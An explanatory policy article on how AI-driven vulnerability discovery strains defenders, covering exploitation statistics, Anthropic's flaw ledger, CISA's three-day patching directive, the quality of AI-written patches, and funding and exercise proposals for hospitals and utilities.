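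Monitoring can detect an attack without recognizing the exploit. If a clinic's web server starts copying thousands of patient records at 3 a.m., that looks suspicious however the attacker got in. But the clinic gains little if nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m., so a small organization needs either a shared night-time service or software that cuts off the server automatically. Monitoring can also miss an attacker who copies the records slowly enough to look normal.

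Backups and manual operation help defenders maintain or restore services when an attack succeeds. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand at substations. Hospitals find it harder to work manually for long. Ransomware forced Irish hospitals back to paper records in May 2021, and the country's health service took about four months to restore all its servers, so a plan for a one-day outage would have been of little use.

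These defenses work better in combination. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into the clinic's network, a 30% chance of then reaching the patient records, and a 40% chance of copying them before anybody reacts. The chance of doing all three is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4%.

A zero-day that always gets the attacker in raises the chance to 12%, five times worse but still far from certain. If the same faulty product also guards the patient records, the attacker gets past both barriers and the chance rises to 40%. The percentages are invented, but they show why it is risky to buy every barrier from one supplier.

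### Is this just ordinary security advice?

CyberScoop points out that the Five Eyes guidance is largely what experts have recommended for decades, and the agencies don't claim otherwise. But many organizations have never followed it. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites figures from the telecom company Verizon on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organizations completely fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair was 43 days.

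AI makes this delay more dangerous. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a new patch into a working exploit. An organization that takes 43 days to install the patch is exposed for 13 days. If a model can build the exploit in one day, the same organization is exposed for 42 days. The Singapore agency thinks AI can turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack within hours.

AI also changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small water utility has a 5% chance of producing a $100,000 ransom, for an average return of $5,000. An attacker wouldn't spend $20,000 on expert labor for that, but an automated attack costing $200 would be very profitable. In the British tests, a long attack run cost $85 or less. Small organizations have often been safe because they weren't worth an expert's time, and they may soon lose that protection.

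The third change is scale. A criminal group with ten skilled hackers can run only a few careful intrusions at once, while a group with enough computing power can run hundreds. The victims would then compete for the same small pool of people who know how to clean up after an attack.

So far, attacks have increased but not surged. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's threat researchers counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have patches, rather than to many more zero-days. This suggests that installing patches would still prevent many attacks.

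### More than 100,000 flaws

Patching faster is difficult because the number of known flaws is growing quickly. VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by November 13, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from KIberblick, a German site about AI. Another count was 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Some of it has other causes, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions changes in how organizations report flaws.

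Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equivalent to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers exploited flaws found with AI at a similar rate (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%).

Defenders had more attacks to stop, even though a smaller percentage of flaws was exploited. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. The 1.4% approximates a flaw's chance of being exploited, because some of the 495 could be older flaws that attackers only recently started exploiting. The figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, perhaps including those by spy agencies.

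### Few fixes in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the November 2 version, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes dated from the previous two months.

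VulnCheck's count of 217 fixed flaws, about 4% of those reported, is probably too low. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of the 5,087 it had disclosed, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's count includes every flaw for which a patch has appeared, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The 12% figure is the better measure of repairs, but it is still low.

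Both figures leave out a lot. The ledger covers open-source projects, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. More than 4,600 of its entries were added after early September, which left little time to fix them. The ledger also can't show how many users have installed a patch. VulnCheck sells a service for choosing which flaws to fix, so it benefits when the number of reports looks unmanageable.

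Checking that the flaws are real is still the slowest step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months its models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic now lets maintainers ask for the unchecked reports, and it has sent nearly 5,000.

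That moves the work onto volunteers. Poireault reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability. Six were minor, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings are real, but its *About this dashboard* shows that this rate covers only findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. Curl's code is heavily audited and so an unusually hard test, which means curl's results don't show how accurate the reports are in general.

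The delay may already be leading others to rediscover the same vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and about 1,670 in November, though some may be Anthropic's own repeats.

### Which flaws should come first?

An organization that can't fix every flaw needs to first fix the ones attackers are most likely to use. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 unpatched flaws, attackers will eventually use 14 of them, and its staff can fix 100 a month. If they work in random order, they can expect to fix 1.4 of the 14 in the first month. If a ranking puts 80% of those 14 among the first 100, they fix about 11. They would need to fix 800 flaws a month in random order to do as well.

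Now suppose that AI makes exploits so cheap that attackers use 5% of the flaws, or 50 of the 1,000:

| Order of repair | Attackers use 14 | Attackers use 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.4 fixed, 12.6 left | 5 fixed, 45 left |
| Ranking that catches 80% | 11.2 fixed, 2.8 left | 40 fixed, 10 left |
| Ranking that catches only 40% | 5.6 fixed, 8.4 left | 20 fixed, 30 left |

The good ranking is equally accurate in both columns, but at 5% it leaves ten dangerous flaws after a month instead of about three, and an attacker may need only one. The last row is there because a ranking usually relies on past attacks. An undisclosed model might make it easy to exploit flaws that human attackers used to ignore, and the ranking would still put those flaws at the bottom.

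A severity score alone is a poor way to rank flaws. Suppose the hospital's software makers rate half of the 1,000 flaws as high or critical, and all 14 dangerous ones are in that half. Fixing that half in random order would still eliminate only 2.8 of the dangerous flaws, on average, in the first month. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends also considering whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, and how much an attack would harm the organization.

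### CISA's three-day rule

The US government now requires its own agencies to use a ranking of this kind. CISA (2026) issued a directive on June 10, citing AI as one reason for the change. Agencies have to ask four questions about each flaw:

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system?
2. Are attackers already using the flaw?
3. Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
4. Would it give the attacker control of the system?

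If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to deal with the flaw. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) explains that the agency can also disable the system or take it off the internet, which is important when no patch exists yet. In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. This rule is sensible for zero-days, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

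CISA tried the method on one large agency's flaws. About 1% fell under the three-day limit, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. At the same rates, the hospital's list would have 10 urgent repairs and 600 that could wait. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

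The second question is the weak point when nobody has seen the attacker's model, because the answer for a flaw that the model has found is "no" until somebody detects the first attack. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, has a better rule for a different question, which is whether an attacker can automate an exploit. FedRAMP (2026) tells cloud companies to assume that an attacker can, unless they have evidence otherwise. CISA should tell agencies to make the same assumption, at least for systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

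Agencies have had to meet the directive's deadlines since December 7, 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. However, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in a previous CISA directive. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had no power to make them comply.

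CISA's reduced staff also has more to do. In June, PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) described many new AI duties. In October, the agency began a yearlong review of its services while rebuilding after the cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. That month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, also reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving. Four days later, federal agencies had until that Thursday to address flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. CISA will need more experienced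 staff if emergencies like this become routine.

### Can AI do the repairs?

AI can help defenders patch software, but they should check its patches before installing them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or passed the tests without fixing the underlying mistake.

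In the clinic's case, a model might add the missing check to the page that displays test results but not to the link that downloads them. The patch would pass a test of the page, so the clinic would think it was safe.

The study tested only six flaws, chosen to be difficult, and the strongest models are now better than the two it tested. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and had expected poor results. Even so, a bad patch can be worse than none if it convinces people that they have solved the problem. Models are probably most useful for drafting patches and writing extra tests, while somebody who knows the program decides what to install. This saves time, but the number of skilled reviewers still limits how quickly flaws can be fixed.

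### Money and rules for everyone else

CISA's directive binds only federal civilian agencies. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a much wider effort. Parts of it already exist:

| CSIS proposal | What already exists |
|---|---|
| A federal clearinghouse to coordinate repairs | Gold Eagle, which companies can choose to join |
| Minimum security rules for all software that the government and its contractors buy | FedRAMP's new rules, which cover only cloud services |
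| A national record of breaches, with quarterly public reports | A 2022 law on reporting incidents, but not the research center CSIS wants to manage the data |
| A law that requires, or at least rewards, finding and fixing flaws | CISA's directive, which covers only federal civilian agencies |
| Public money for utilities, small businesses and open-source projects | Company programs such as OpenAI's, and some earlier federal grants |

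Procurement rules could have the quickest effect. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes applying the new software requirements six months after the government sets them. FedRAMP, for example, had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, but moved the date up to December 7, 2026 because of CISA's directive. Cloud companies that still don't comply after March 7, 2027 will lose their certification and therefore their federal customers, which is a stronger penalty than CISA can impose on a federal agency. Private customers of the same services should also benefit if the companies fix flaws for everyone at once.

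The record of breaches would show whether attacks were becoming faster or more automated, which could be an early sign of a new model. As of July 2026, CISA planned to finish its incident-reporting rule under the 2022 law, CIRCIA, that September (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*). Incident reports will be useful only if CISA has enough people to read them.

Funding is a harder problem. A 2021 US law set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cyber defense, which is also the stated size of OpenAI's program. Split equally among the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems and 6,000 hospitals, $1 billion would give each about $18,000. If a security specialist costs $200,000 a year, the same money would pay for 5,000 of them for a year, or one for every 11 organizations. Shared regional teams are therefore a much better use of the money than small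 individual grants.

Small organizations can also move their systems to a large cloud provider, as CSIS suggests, and get much the same protection as big companies. This would suit the clinic, though a serious flaw at the provider could affect thousands of clinics at once. Cloud hosting is a poor fit for the machines that run a water plant, some of which are decades old. Separating their control system from the internet and practicing manual operation will often be more realistic than replacing everything.

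### Practicing for an attack nobody can patch

Governments and critical companies should rehearse responding to an attack before a patch is available. An exercise for a hospital might begin with a call from CISA warning that attackers are using a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's remote-access product, and that the maker expects to need ten days to write a patch. Staff would have to decide who can switch the product off and how doctors will see records without it, and check whether intruders are already inside. They should then restore one real system from its backup and time the process. Many plans assume that the backup works, and this test would let staff find out before a real attack if it doesn't.

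A national exercise should test what happens when many organizations need help at the same time. If 500 utilities and hospitals are hacked in the same week, and the available specialists can handle 50 a week, the last victims will wait more than two months. The government needs to decide in advance who gets help first and which private security firms it can call on. It should also find out which water plants can run by hand for that long.
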